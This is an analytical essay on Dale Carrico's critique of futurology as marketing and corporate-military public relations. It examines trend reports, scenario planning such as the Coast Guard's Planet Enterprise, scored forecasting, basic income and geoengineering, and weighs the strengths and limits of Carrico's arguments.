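# Dale Carrico's critique of futurology as marketing and corporate-military public relations

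## Who Dale Carrico is and what they mean by futurology

Dale Carrico is an American scholar of rhetoric who taught critical theory in the San Francisco Bay Area for roughly 25 years. Outside the classroom, they have worked mostly on a long argument against futurology. Carrico uses the word for all forecasting of technology and society for a public or a client, including think-tank papers, TED talks and much everyday "tech" talk. *Anti-Futurological Critique in a Nutshell* (2015), a three-sentence blog post, calls futurology "a marketing, not a critical thinking, practice". Carrico concludes from this that futurist movements are at best consumer fandoms, and at worst inflate the exaggerations of advertising into a faith.

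But everybody forecasts, Carrico included, as a commenter named Justin Waters pointed out underneath the post. Waters gave as an example Carrico's recent remark that "the Big Database" is always framing people in advance for eventual prosecution. Carrico answered that the remark described the present, in which data collection already marks people out as targets, and that only a clumsy reading would turn it into prophecy. They also quoted an earlier essay in which they grant that every real discipline builds models and so has "a foresight dimension". An engineer who estimates when a bridge will need new cables is therefore not a futurologist. Carrico objects to forecasting as a profession in its own right, with no particular science underneath it. That narrower target is sensible, but the defence of the remark is weaker, since plenty of think-tank authors could also reply that they only describe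 a present whose implications matter.

The definition is also political. In *Syllabus for My Upcoming Summer Intensive* (2020), Carrico told students that futurology is a "pseudo-scientific discipline confusing marketing with understanding" and the typical way of justifying corporate militarism and neoliberalism, the policy outlook that favours markets, deregulation and private provision. Carrico often uses "corporate-military" to describe the interests that large companies and armed forces share. In Carrico's view, think-tank forecasters serve those interests. The link to deregulation and the military needs a separate argument from the marketing claim, because people also advertise vaccines and public libraries.

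### From fellow to critic

Carrico earned a doctorate in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005, and taught there and at the San Francisco Art Institute. From 2004 to 2008 they held a fellowship at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The institute, co-founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was close to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human bodies and minds by technical means. Carrico later attacked the institute and described its preoccupations as "more or less continuous" with those of openly transhumanist organisations. Their earlier participation probably explains why they distinguish so carefully between factions that an outsider would lump together, and perhaps some of Carrico's temper.

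Carrico published most of this work on a blog, Amor Mundi, and it stops fairly abruptly. In March 2020 the Art Institute announced that it would enrol no new class that autumn, as KQED reported in *The San Francisco Art Institute Will Never Be What It Once Was*. Carrico lost their teaching work there the same year. The school ended its courses and dismissed its faculty in 2022, according to EdSource's *S.F. Art Institute to close after merger falls through*. Months of online teaching had left Carrico with hundreds of pages of lecture transcripts, including a book-length set on futurology and "design" culture, but no book seems to have followed. The last clear public trace is a reading list for a six-week remote course, which Carrico posted as *Syllabus for My Berkeley Summer Intensive This Year, Intro to Critique* (2021). Little or nothing they wrote on futurology after that is easy to find,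 so the argument as it stands predates ChatGPT.

### Three distinctions

The fullest version of Carrico's critique is *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013), an essay for the journal *Existenz* that Carrico was still recommending in 2015 as concise and comprehensive. The essay draws seven distinctions and claims little originality for them. Carrico thinks the distinctions are useful because anyone can grasp them, yet people regularly ignore them. The case against futurology depends mostly on three of them.

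Carrico holds that there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular artifacts and techniques. Some are in use, some are in landfill, some are without investors so far, and some, such as clothes and cultivated land, are so familiar that nobody counts them as technology any more. It therefore makes little sense to say that technology is accelerating, because certain lines of research are speeding up for now while others stall or vanish. For the same reason, nobody can be simply for or against technology. Carrico's counterexample is the Luddites, whose name now means people who hate machines. The historical Luddites were skilled users of tools, and they were right to fear that the rich were using certain machines to concentrate wealth at their expense.

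Carrico draws here on the French critic Roland Barthes, who in *Mythologies* described myth as depoliticised speech, which presents arrangements that people made, and could remake, as if they were facts of nature. "Technology is transforming work" is an example, because it doesn't mention employers.

People can say true things with a general noun, as they often do with "medicine," which covers just as mixed a collection. Carrico's point holds where the noun hides who decides and who pays, and a reader has to check each sentence for that.

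Carrico argues similarly that all progress is progress toward an end that somebody holds, such as equality or a larger gross domestic product, and that the word loses its meaning without one. The running example is "enhancement." Drilling pupils to do their best in compulsory examinations could plausibly be called an enhancement, but it displaces the critical and sociable temper that a different schooling might have given them. To call the result an enhancement without qualification is to pretend that nobody disputes the trade-off. Carrico cites C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* that "Man's" power over nature is really power in the hands of some people, who may or may not let others benefit.

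Carrico argues that forecasters turn progress into destiny when they stop asking what ends it serves and announce its arrival anyway. Carrico's examples include nuclear energy "too cheap to meter", which in Carrico's account brought ruinously expensive plants and waste that nobody knows how to store safely, and the paperless office, which filled with printouts. Because Carrico lists only failed promises and does not count the forecasts that came true, the list shows that confident forecasts can go wrong, which few people would deny, but not how often. The most informative example is automation, which forecasters promised would bring general prosperity and leisure. Productivity did rise, but the gains went to the top of the income distribution because the political means of sharing them, strong collective bargaining or progressive taxation, were missing.

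Carrico distinguishes futurity from "The Future". Futurity is the openness of the present, which exists because many people with different interests are still arguing over the world they share and changing it. "The Future" is a single destination that someone announces in advance, and Carrico takes it to be a magnified picture of the announcer's own hopes and fears. Carrico finds even the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling's line that "the future is a process, not a destination" inadequate, because a process that runs in only one direction soon becomes a destination again.

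One of Carrico's examples of destiny illustrates this contrast. Carrico complains that US senators quote futurologists on lengthening lives when proposing to raise the retirement age and the age of eligibility for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Yet life expectancy at retirement has risen much more slowly for people who work for a living. Those workers could argue about how long people should work, but treating longer lives as settled makes the question look like arithmetic. A pension system arguably has to assume some life expectancy, and Carrico's allowance for models seems to permit that, so the dispute is over who may contest the figure and what follows from it.

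Carrico's idea of futurity draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that freedom lies in people acting together politically, with consequences that none of them can know beforehand. Carrico calls Arendt "my hero" in a passage that the P2P Foundation reposted in *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, and named the blog after Arendt's motto, *amor mundi*, love of the world.

### The ordinary version and the extreme one

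Carrico sorts forecasters into two groups but insists that they sound much alike. Mainstream futurology appears in World Bank reports, think-tank white papers and corporate presentations, where authors pick out trends and sketch scenarios. Superlative futurism is his name for movements that expect technology to bring superintelligence, vastly extended life or unlimited abundance.

According to Carrico, superlative futurists exaggerate ordinary public concerns until these no longer resemble policy. Medical research and access to healthcare become a project of near-immortality, the administration of general welfare becomes a promise of such plenty that nobody need argue over shares, and network security and usable software become the hope of a superintelligent machine. Carrico reads the results as technical versions of God's omnipotence, benevolence and omniscience.

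In Carrico's account, advertising is the raw material of futurology. Carrico describes late-night infomercials in which a young model applies anti-ageing cream among computer-drawn strands of DNA, and finds an "absolute continuity" between that picture and the hope of living on as an avatar in cyberspace. Mainstream and superlative futurology share a taste for reductive explanation (market pieties, evolutionary just-so stories, biology described as computing and computing as biology) and a sales hyperbole "bordering on arrant fraud", but they have different customers. Mainstream forecasters offer investors profitable short-term predictions, while superlative ones offer long-term predictions to believers, who give them attention and money and often belong to organisations with membership dues.

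In a passage reposted by the P2P Foundation, Carrico gives two reasons for spending years on such small movements. The extremists provide "unusually distilled illustrations" of habits also found in respectable talk of development and globalisation, and they exert a "disproportionate and deranging influence" on public decisions about technology. Resemblance is enough to support the first claim, and Carrico points out many examples. The second is harder to support, because it requires evidence that officials or investors took up transhumanist ideas and acted on them. A similar tone doesn't show this, because both groups might have learned to talk from the same advertisements.

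The word "marketing" is also an imperfect fit. A regular commenter on the 2015 post observed that futurists market to people who badly want the product, even when it does not exist and may never, and that at this point selling becomes religion. Carrico agreed, adding that the kinship of religion and salesmanship "looms ever larger" in Carrico's own thinking. But a preacher who believes the sermon is not much like an advertising executive. If transhumanists are sincere, and Carrico mostly writes as though they are, then "marketing" has to describe how their texts affect readers rather than what the writers intend.

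### Reading as evidence

Many futurologists reject Carrico's interpretations of their writing, but Carrico considers this usually "neither here nor there", since writers do not always know why they say what they say. Interpreting a text without deferring to its author's own account is ordinary practice in literary study. Carrico's evidence throughout is close reading, which involves asking what a text invites its readers to identify with and what it leaves out. Carrico also considers close reading a political activity. In the blog post *thinking what we are doing* (2017), they argue that Marx's analysis of commodities recommends a radical way of reading, one that changes the world by interpreting it.

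Carrico adds some institutional history to this reading. Max More, for example, founded an early transhumanist institute, co-edited *The Transhumanist Reader* and ran the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which preserves bodies at low temperature in the hope of later revival. More also contributed to the same volume of *Existenz*. Carrico thinks it worth considering how these jobs shape what More writes and how More responds to critics. That is a fair question about anyone who runs an organisation, but it doesn't affect whether More's arguments are sound.

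Carrico does not sample forecasts, count how many came true, or test what readers believed or bought afterwards. Close reading can establish that a scenario is built like an advertisement, but not whether it sold anything. Carrico also sets aside the scenario writers' own denials, which removes one of the few ways a reading like this could turn out to be wrong.

### Reception

Carrico's blog lists endorsements, several of which mix praise with criticism. The writer Evgeny Morozov called Carrico's work a "rather close but correct reading". The science journalist Chris Mooney called it "highly rhetorical nitpicking", though fun to read, and Sterling found it "pretty breathless, but I guess it had to be said". Carrico also printed warmer lines from the novelist Charlie Stross and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale.

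Carrico also won approval from The New Atlantis, a conservative-leaning journal, whose blog called one of Carrico's rants against transhumanists "pretty much spot-on", even though Carrico regards conservative defenders of human nature as the transhumanists' mirror image. The same post objected to Carrico's habitual label for the movement, "Robot Cultists". Its author thought the comparison with a cult was mostly wrong and that repeating it made Carrico sound "as insular as his targets".

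The *Existenz* essay is the main statement of Carrico's argument in a scholarly journal. Nearly everything else is on the blog or in syllabuses, and the readers who praised the argument were mostly journalists and novelists rather than academics.

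## Why Carrico reads trends and scenarios as sales texts

Carrico's claim that forecasting is a form of marketing rests mostly on a reading of two common forecasting devices, the trend and the scenario. A trend is a direction of change that somebody says is under way. A scenario is a short description of a possible future, which planners write to help an organisation think through how it would respond.

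### From trend to sale

Carrico discusses trends in one dense paragraph of the *Existenz* essay, where he jokes, "Whenever I hear the word trend, I reach for my brain." His argument has four steps, illustrated below with the example of the supposed end of the office.

First, a writer picks a few past events from a great many (laptop sales, empty floors downtown, a bank's announcement) and arranges them in a sequence. The events happened, but the writer created the sequence. Carrico insists that a trend made this way has no force of its own, so it can't empty a building the way a finance director's decision can.

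The futurologist then extends the trend line into the future and writes as though already there. Carrico compares this to fashion, where authorities also announce trends from a vantage point that doesn't exist. He calls such statements "prescriptions masquerading as descriptions". For example, "the office is disappearing" sounds like a report, but anyone who owns an office will hear advice to sell.

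Readers then look for themselves in the story, and here they probably identify with the manager who saw it coming, not the one who signed a ten-year lease. The last step is the sale, because readers usually have to buy something to become the far-sighted manager, perhaps software or a consultant's time.

The second step is the best supported. The historian Jenny Andersson reached a similar view by a different method, interviewing futurists and searching archives for their history. In an essay on the futures industry, Andersson (2019) describes prediction as a "market-making device". On this account, forecasters put out images of the future so that other people will coordinate around them, and that coordination can make the images real.

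Carrico's step from identification to sale is weaker. Novels also invite readers to identify with someone, and most novels don't promote any other product. By classing trend reports among "promotional genres" at the outset, Carrico assumes what he needs to show. Someone would still have to show who is selling what in any given report.

The first step is too broad. Carrico warns in the essay that the average global temperature is rising, which is itself a trend. Carrico's concession about disciplines that build models covers this case, because climate scientists can explain why the temperature rises, and other people can run their models and find faults in them. A trend in Carrico's bad sense is only a line on a chart, without such an explanation. But this distinction separates good forecasting from bad and doesn't condemn forecasting itself. Demographers who project the number of eighty-year-olds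 in 2050 also have a model, and their charts appear in the kind of development-bank report that Carrico classes as futurology.

### Scenery without a plot

Carrico treats the scenario as science fiction without plot, character or theme. Only the scenery remains, hence the name "scenario". Readers have to supply the characters, and they mostly imagine themselves. In Amor Mundi's *Futurology Is Usually Worse Than Bad SF* (2009), Carrico added that futurologists seem to take their own clumsiness as a sign that they are doing science. According to Amor Mundi's *Scattered Speculations on Vulgar Science Fiction Through the Futurological Looking Glass* (2015), futurologists also borrow settings that working novelists would reject as clichés, because familiar things seem plausible.

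Almost in passing, in the comments under the 2009 post, Carrico made a better argument against scenarios as a planning tool than that they are badly written. Suppose an author imagines that people now living will survive for three centuries, or that tiny factories will make food and shelter for next to nothing, and then "derives" principles for present-day policy from that picture. The picture came from the author's assumptions, and usually from the author's hopes, so the derivation only restates them as if they were discoveries.

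Carrico's political objection is that scenarios limit people to "a handful of choices on a menu" that established actors have written. Planners often offer several futures to avoid relying on a single prediction. Carrico thinks this hardly helps and calls the result "counterfeit complexity", since choosing among the listed futures still means accepting the list.

Carrico illustrates futurology's likeness to advertising by comparing the anti-ageing infomercial, with its computer-drawn DNA, to US Air Force recruitment films that show orbital space stations exploding, with the slogan "It's not science fiction!" Both invite viewers to imagine themselves in the scene, and both borrow the authority of science without explaining what the cream does to a cell or who would be shooting at the space station, and why. The same form sells both cosmetics and enlistment, which helps explain why Carrico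 writes "corporate-military" as one word. Everyone knows what an advertisement is for, but critics and defenders of think-tank papers disagree about what those papers are for, and a likeness in form can't settle that disagreement.

### Whether the whole genre is corrupt

Richard Eskow, a health policy analyst, challenged Carrico on this in the comments on the 2009 post. He asked for examples, and asked whether Carrico was criticizing neoliberal fellow travellers, certain subcultures, or an entire genre as "corrupting and corrupted". Eskow said that many people invent a small what-if to explore a point, and that every genre has some weak writing.

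Carrico replied that the answer was "pretty close to 'yes'", but that some futurology was better than the rest, partly because it was self-critical. Carrico's favourite futurologist was Jamais Cascio, who had doubted their own field enough to wonder whether to call it something else. But Carrico still counted Cascio's interest in geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) as "futurology in the bad sense".

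Eskow remained less hostile to futurology but agreed that most of it reflects the present. Eskow illustrated this with a grandfather's memory of a nineteenth-century schoolbook, which claimed that astronomers had seen people on the moon. The astronomers supposedly couldn't make out individuals, only the crowds gathering for church on Sunday mornings.

The exemption for Cascio is more important than Carrico acknowledges. If self-criticism can make a piece of futurology acceptable, then a scenario isn't objectionable because of its form alone, and a critic has to judge each one separately. The exemption also seems inconsistent with Carrico's habit of ignoring what futurologists say about their own intentions. The two may be compatible if the self-criticism has to be visible in the work itself, but Carrico doesn't say this explicitly.

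Justin Waters's objection that Carrico predicts too applies better to the *Existenz* essay, which advises readers not to expect a superintelligent machine "any time soon" if its advocates' assumptions are as wrongheaded as they seem. This is a forecast with a vague date and no model behind it. The concession about disciplines doesn't cover it, because rhetoricians don't model computers. It's hard to argue about technology for long without making such forecasts, so forecasting can't be the fault in itself. Carrico needs the narrower complaint about forecasts whose assumptions and customers are hidden.

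### From nuclear war to Coca-Cola

The history of scenario planning supports much of Carrico's "corporate-military" label. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook 2017) traces the technique from American planning for thermonuclear war to company boardrooms. The central figure is Herman Kahn, who worked until 1960 at RAND, a think tank serving the Air Force, and became notorious for arguing that a nuclear war was survivable. In December 1969 Kahn's next employer, the Hudson Institute, began a study of the future of the corporation, sponsored by nearly 100 multinational companies, including Coca-Cola, General Electric and IBM. Fosbrook concludes that the study convinced the institute that it could sell scenarios to corporations.

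But the planners' reasons for adopting scenarios fit Carrico's account less well. They had lost faith in prediction. Energy companies had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because of growth forecasts and ended up with too much capacity. Kahn and others offered stories of plausible futures to supplement numerical forecasts that had proved misleading, without claiming that the stories were probable. Some of the material came from far outside the military. The mythologist Joseph Campbell contributed to a 1974 Stanford Research Institute report that circulated among multinationals, and Shell later brought in the atmospheric scientist James Lovelock.

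Carrico's phrase "pretense to predictive scientificity" suits another RAND product better. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson, 2012) recounts how Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon presented what they called a general theory of prediction in 1964. Helmer boasted that it would let people handle social and political problems as confidently as problems in physics. In their Delphi method, researchers asked experts how likely various developments were and when they would happen, showed them the majority view, and invited them to revise their answers. The questions covered nuclear war, mining on the moon and chemical control of ageing. When the answers converged, the researchers took them to be accurate.

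Futurology also had critics within its own field. *The Future of the World* (Andersson, 2018) describes the early futurists as a mix of Cold War warriors, nuclear scientists, journalists and peace activists. Ossip Flechtheim, a Marxist exile in New York, coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s to mean systematic utopian reflection on the present. The Dutch futurist Fred Polak complained in 1955 that the future had fallen into the hands of admen, politicians and warmongers, which is close to what Carrico argued half a century later. In 1968 the journalist Robert Jungk and the peace researcher Johan Galtung founded Mankind 2000, as Andersson puts it, "to free the future from futurology". Jungk also ran workshops in which citizens discussed their fears and hopes for a neighbourhood or a hospital. These workshops were very close to what Carrico means by futurity, though the people who ran them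 called themselves futurists.

Galtung and Jungk estimated in 1969 that governments, armed forces and large companies had ordered and paid for at least four fifths of the work in the field. This is the closest thing to a figure for Carrico's label, but it is an estimate by opponents, and it includes civilian ministries as well as armed forces. The label also fits Soviet forecasters poorly, because their discipline, *prognostik*, grew out of the five-year plans and they had no consumers to win over. Andersson calls forecasting "a field of control" on both sides of the Iron Curtain, which covers more of the field than "marketing" does.

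The best evidence for the marketing claim comes from a later period, and it suggests that clients were mainly buying the adviser. Fosbrook finds that by the mid-1980s scenario planning had changed from a way of exploring uncertainty into something companies associated with "thought leaders", whose personal authority reassured them when nobody knew what was coming. Andersson likewise dates futurism's involvement with "an exploding market for paid advice" to the 1980s and 1990s.

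### A Coast Guard scenario, read twice

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Planet Enterprise* is a scenario about life in 2020. It is undated, but it describes the late 1990s as the time before everything changed. Every page bears the name of The Futures Group. Theodore Gordon, of the 1964 RAND study, started a consulting firm of that name in 1971, according to The Millennium Project's *Theodore J. Gordon*. Glenn, in *A great gentle Giant has left us*, calls it the first for-profit futurist think tank. The first of the two readings here applies Carrico's method to *Planet Enterprise*, which Carrico doesn't seem to have written about.

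Most of *Planet Enterprise* is an invented lecture in which Michael Porter, a real Harvard strategist who had recommended scenario planning in a 1980s textbook, discusses what the management writer Peter Drucker failed to foresee. In the lecture's world, two or three transnational companies dominate each major industry. They have played governments off against one another to weaken regulation, and American states that resisted have lost factories and tax revenue. Logistics companies bought the Postal Service in 2012. The US military, smaller but technically far ahead of all others, guards world trade.

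Carrico would hardly need to interpret the opening, because the speaker lectures from the future and recounts deregulation as history. Governments "had little choice but to ease their regulatory regimes", and no voter or minister appears to have made the decision. The lecturer attributes doubts about the arrangement to unnamed "cynics", who notice that strict self-regulation keeps out new competitors, that corporate environmentalism may be public relations, and that companies paid for the congressional campaigns. The lecturer also credits self-regulation with preserving fish stocks, but a table at the back of the same document lists them as "greatly diminished". An officer who identifies with this world will find a respectable role in it, which is to make commerce easier.

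That reading fits parts of the text but has trouble explaining the rest. *Planet Enterprise* also contains mass surveillance, a near-miss nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, and a society divided into the "Saved" and the "Drowned". It rates demand for maritime services as low and has private firms carrying out most searches and rescues at sea, which leaves little work for the client, the Coast Guard. Few advertisers tell customers that they will have little work, though consultants sometimes do.

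A planner would start from that low rating. The U.S. Coast Guard (2013) explains the method in a history of its planning programme. In an exercise called Long View, which began in 1998, consultants helped to construct five worlds of 2020, and *Planet Enterprise* looks very much like one of them. Groups of leaders each take one world, work out the best strategy for it, and then test that strategy with the other groups. Strategies that would work, or at least be acceptable, in every world count as "robust". A world with weak government and little for the Coast Guard to do is useful even if nobody believes it is coming, because it rules out any plan that tacitly assumes the opposite. The Coast Guard's guide refers to the "futility" of detailed prediction, and a later scenario, its *Profits and Principles* (2007), carries a notice that such texts are not a forecast "in any way".

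Carrico would probably dismiss the notice as another denial by an author. The workshop procedure is harder to dismiss because it is how people actually used the text, and it largely answers the charge of false prophecy.

It does less about which futures are on offer. More than 600 people had worked on the programme by 2013. The Coast Guard lists officers, senior enlisted personnel, civilian staff, contractors, officials from other agencies and the private sector, but doesn't mention unions or fishing communities. Participants could ask how to operate in a world where companies had beaten the regulators, but the method gave them no occasion to ask whether the companies should win. This may be proper restraint for a military service, which has no business setting the country's economic policy. Citizens do have a role in setting that policy, so the same five scenarios would be a much poorer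 guide for them.

It is hard to tell whether the exercise improved any decisions. The Coast Guard says that Long View produced its concept of Maritime Domain Awareness, a scheme for sharing information about activity at sea, two years before the September 2001 attacks. It also says that the idea came from a national commission, and that the exercise's strategies entered formal planning unevenly because nobody had tied them to the budget. According to *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025), the programme was still issuing reports in 2025, on subjects including Antarctica and the seabed. That it has lasted so long shows that the service wants it, but is not quite evidence that it improves decisions.

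### Selling something and being wrong

Carrico moves rather easily from the claim that a text promotes something to the claim that it is false. The *Existenz* essay finds "something suspiciously akin to fraud" in both ordinary and extreme futurology, and fraud requires a falsehood. But a sales text can be true. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who made microchips for a living, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate and projected that this would continue. The projection was good for business, and chipmakers later used it as a target, but it was also roughly right for decades.

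Promotion changes how much a forecast counts as evidence. If a company would announce a boom in its own market whether or not one was coming, its announcement is almost no evidence either way, and listeners should keep the view they already held. Carrico's reading therefore justifies ignoring the company's forecast, but concluding that the boom won't happen would require evidence about the market.

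Scored forecasting is one way to get such evidence. Forecasters give the probability that a definite event will happen by a definite date, and their accuracy is usually measured afterwards with the Brier score. This is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25 every time. Over many questions, a public record of these scores distinguishes people who know something from people who only sound as if they do, whoever pays them. Andersson's 2019 essay ends with the question of what accountability to ask of futurists, and such a record would also be one answer to that.

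Such records count against one of Carrico's stronger claims, that insider information is the only reliable source of profitable short-term predictions. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team found volunteers who used only public information and stayed well ahead of other forecasters year after year. Carrico could reply that accurate forecasts aren't necessarily profitable, since an investor has to beat a market whose prices may already reflect them. That would defend his claim about profit, but he could no longer suggest that forecasting without inside knowledge is only salesmanship.

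Scenarios can't be scored for accuracy the way probabilistic forecasts can. In *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, Scoblic rightly separates the government's experiments with probabilistic prediction from the Coast Guard's foresight work. The scenario *Planet Enterprise* included the sale of the Postal Service, but its users never gave that sale a probability, so nobody can fairly count the Postal Service's survival against it. This also means that later events can't expose a bad scenario. Carrico's kind of close reading is most useful for texts like these, which influence plans without making definite claims.

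The complaint about menus also applies to forecasters with good scores. A forecaster might put the chance that Congress will raise the retirement age by 2035 at 30 per cent and have an excellent record on such questions, but someone still chose to ask about the retirement age and not about the taxes that could pay for keeping it where it is.

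## How hype and techno-fixes are said to serve deregulation

Carrico uses hype and techno-fixes to explain why talk about the future so often leaves out taxes, wages and regulation. Hype is the inflated language that companies and technology journalists use to announce new things. A techno-fix is a technical remedy for a problem whose causes are largely political.

### Old goods under new names

In the tweet series *techniques of futurity against future*, Carrico (2016) accuses "tech talkers" of passing off stale goods as new and of presenting "deregulation as disruption, precarity as progress". Precarity here means insecure work, without steady hours or benefits.

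Such names can have legal effects. Uber described itself as a technology company that put drivers in touch with passengers, and a technology company doesn't need a taxi licence. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber provided a transport service, which left member states free to regulate it as one. Carrico's remark about disruption fits Uber's argument, though the ruling shows that a court doesn't have to accept the name a company chooses.

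Carrico also complains that broken promises never count against the next one. The *Existenz* essay lists nuclear power, the paperless office and other disappointments with the refrain "it does not matter". It suggests that the failures don't matter because futurologists base their promises on general laws, which no number of failed products can disprove. For example, they argue that medical knowledge grows exponentially, so doctors will one day cure every disease, or that competition lowers prices, so everything will become cheap.

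Carrico (2015), in *More Signs of The Singularity!*, added The Machine, a computer that Hewlett-Packard had announced the year before. HP planned to build its memory from memristors, components that keep their data when the power is off, and to carry signals between the parts with light. But HP couldn't make memristors cheaply or in commercial volume, and it cut the project back. Carrico joked that The Machine might still find buyers through late-night infomercials. He also quoted at length a news report that called the project "pretty much dead", so the press had noticed the failure. HP's successor company did show a prototype in 2017, with ordinary memory chips. Carrico's complaint applies better to the general expectation of breakthroughs, because no manufacturer can be blamed when they don't arrive.

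In tweets from 2016, Carrico says the automation forecasters of the 1950s mistook a political problem for a technical one, and that their error was not really one of prediction. Tracking the accuracy of forecasts more carefully therefore wouldn't satisfy him.

### The techno-fix in two steps

The day after the post about The Machine, Carrico began a thread on how this mistake happens. Someone first describes a problem with political causes as a technical problem, so a technical remedy looks like the obvious response when it is offered. Critics tend to attack the remedy, but Carrico thinks the earlier description does most of the harm, because it hides the problem's history and the people with a stake in it.

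The thread's main example is insecure work. In Carrico's account, jobs became insecure because politicians and employers attacked unions, removed regulations and shifted taxes away from the rich. He says futurologists instead blame technology for taking jobs. This hides the politicians and employers responsible, and workers can't bargain with technology or vote it out of office. The remedy that follows is a basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody. Carrico argues that if the payment replaces other entitlements, it is "feudalism masquerading as emancipation", because people get enough to live on but no power to refuse bad terms.

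Carrico sees the same pattern in driverless cars and online university courses. He argues that driverless cars distract from proposals for public transport, and that promoters of online courses dismiss defenders of public education as Luddites. He thinks dreams of genetic cures likewise draw attention away from access to healthcare, and cites the writer Mike Davis's quip that the greatest miracle medicine is clean water.

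Carrico does support basic income. *A Neoliberalization of Basic Income Discourse?* backs it alongside public healthcare, free education and public housing, and traces that tradition from Thomas Paine to Martin Luther King. The essay also offers a test for telling allies from opponents. If someone has spent this month's payment and then needs an operation or a lawyer, do they still have a right to help? Advocates who say yes want basic income to supplement the welfare state, while those who say no want it as a replacement.

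Some advocates openly fail this test. A contributor to the libertarian journal Cato Unbound asked in 2014 whether it would be better "just to scrap the whole system and write the poor a check". *What's the welfare initiative uniting liberals and conservatives?* (De Rugy, 2014) describes the economist Charles Murray's plan to replace other social programmes with $11,000 per adult. Carrico was right that some people see dismantling social programmes as a selling point.

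But the *Cato Unbound* argument starts from the cost of welfare and from benefit rules that penalise extra work, and it doesn't depend on robots. The warnings about jobs came largely from other writers. Naked Capitalism's *Robots, Universal Basic Income, and the Welfare State* (2017) names the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the author Martin Ford, who both supported a basic income because they expected machines to displace workers. In his thread, Carrico treats these two groups as one. Murray did combine the arguments in 2016, when he defended his plan partly on the ground that technology would wipe out whole occupations. The sequence Carrico describes therefore does occur, but it isn't the usual route to basic income.

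The first step is harder to judge, because it depends on what made work insecure. Carrico wrote in the same month that automation had failed to bring higher pay and shorter weeks "only because" it coincided with the destruction of organised labour. Some economists give technology a much larger share of the blame. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2022 that automation of routine work accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure over four decades. The sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld had earlier attributed between a fifth and a third of the growth in wage inequality to the decline of unions. Both explanations can be partly right, since an employer who faces a weak union can automate on its own terms. But "only" is too strong, and talk of technology taking jobs is not just a disguise for politics. Such talk is still a poor guide to action,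 because a legislature can decide who shares the savings even when a machine does replace a worker.

### Geoengineering as a way of talking

Carrico's fullest example is geoengineering, discussed in *What Are People Really Talking About When They Talk About "Geo-Engineering"?* (2012) on Amor Mundi. The essay was first published by *The Futurist*, the World Future Society's magazine, so Carrico was addressing futurologists.

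Carrico begins by declining to debate geoengineering because, he says, there is nothing to debate. In his account, no examples exist, and the proposals are too vague to support engineering plans or a budget. When someone does work out the details of a proposal, such as dumping iron in the ocean or spraying sulphur into the sky, critics find so many hazards and legal obstacles that serious people drop it. Yet enthusiasm for geoengineering in general persists after every rejection. Carrico concludes that the word refers to a way of talking, with its own recurring images and arguments, rather than to any technique or plan.

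The favourite images of geoengineering are orbiting mirrors, tanker fleets, airships and great vertical pipes that cool the surface of the sea. People only occasionally include tree planting or white roofs, which according to Carrico were the only such projects anyone had carried out. They never include fuel-efficiency standards, bike lanes or soot filters, even though national laws of that kind might add up to an effort just as large. In Amor Mundi's *Reactionary Fruits of Futurology, "Geo-Engineering" Edition* (2011), Carrico asked what the proposals had in common and how they differed from existing policy, and suspected that the new word "geo-engineering" was itself the product, since relabelling old goods is "the essence of advertizing".

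There is a fairly good defence for excluding fuel standards. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, gives the World Climate Research Programme's definition, which covers only interventions meant to counteract climate change. A fuel standard falls outside that definition because it reduces the emissions that cause the warming.

It is not clear what geoengineering proposals have in common. Some would remove carbon dioxide from the air, which addresses the cause of warming. Others would reflect sunlight, which could lower the average temperature within months but would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) called geoengineering a "poorly defined rubric", which is close to Carrico's complaint. Tree planting normally counts as carbon removal, even if the word "geoengineering" suggests something else.

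In a comment on *Dale Carrico's critique of the fallacy of geo-engineering*, the P2P Foundation's repost of the essay, a reader named Wolfgang Hoeschele suggested another criterion. He said that geoengineering creates new needs that only the largest corporations can meet, while efficiency and pleasant streets remove needs. This criterion explains the choice of images rather well, but it also builds Carrico's conclusion about who benefits into the definition, so no counterexample is possible.

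Carrico objects to geoengineering on political grounds because it would put those who did the damage in charge of repairing it. Advocates imagine large companies and armed forces fighting climate change by industrial means. But some of those companies profited from pollution and paid for campaigns to discredit climate science, and Carrico sees no reason to trust them. The objection is strongest against private control. A public agency might still hire the same contractors, as it does for flood defences, and whether that is acceptable depends on who supervises them.

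### Plan B

Many advocates describe geoengineering as a Plan B in case governments fail to cut emissions. Carrico thinks this makes no sense, because somebody would have to fund, regulate and maintain the project and settle disputes about it. Those are the same political tasks that the advocates have given up on.

In *The Deep Anti-Ecology of the Futurological "Geo-Engineers"* (Amor Mundi, 2011), Carrico makes this point by looking at the verbs in a list by R. Dennis Hansen, a planner and transhumanist in Utah. Hansen had listed schemes for fertilizing the ocean, building artificial trees, spraying seawater and launching reflective disks. Carrico notes that somebody has to do each of these things, and that Hansen hadn't said who.

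This is a good objection, but it assumes that both plans need the same degree of international cooperation. Cutting emissions requires nearly every large economy to accept costs for decades, and each has a reason to let the others go first. A few capable states could start spraying particles into the stratosphere without other countries' agreement. However, Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate.

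Carrico's argument is much stronger about what happens once spraying has begun. If it stopped while greenhouse gases were still high, temperatures would rebound within years, so governments would have to keep the programme going through wars and elections. Lazard's collection adds that models can't closely predict the effects on regional rainfall. A country that suffered a drought would probably blame the programme, and no institution exists to hear the case. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on reflecting sunlight and adopted neither.

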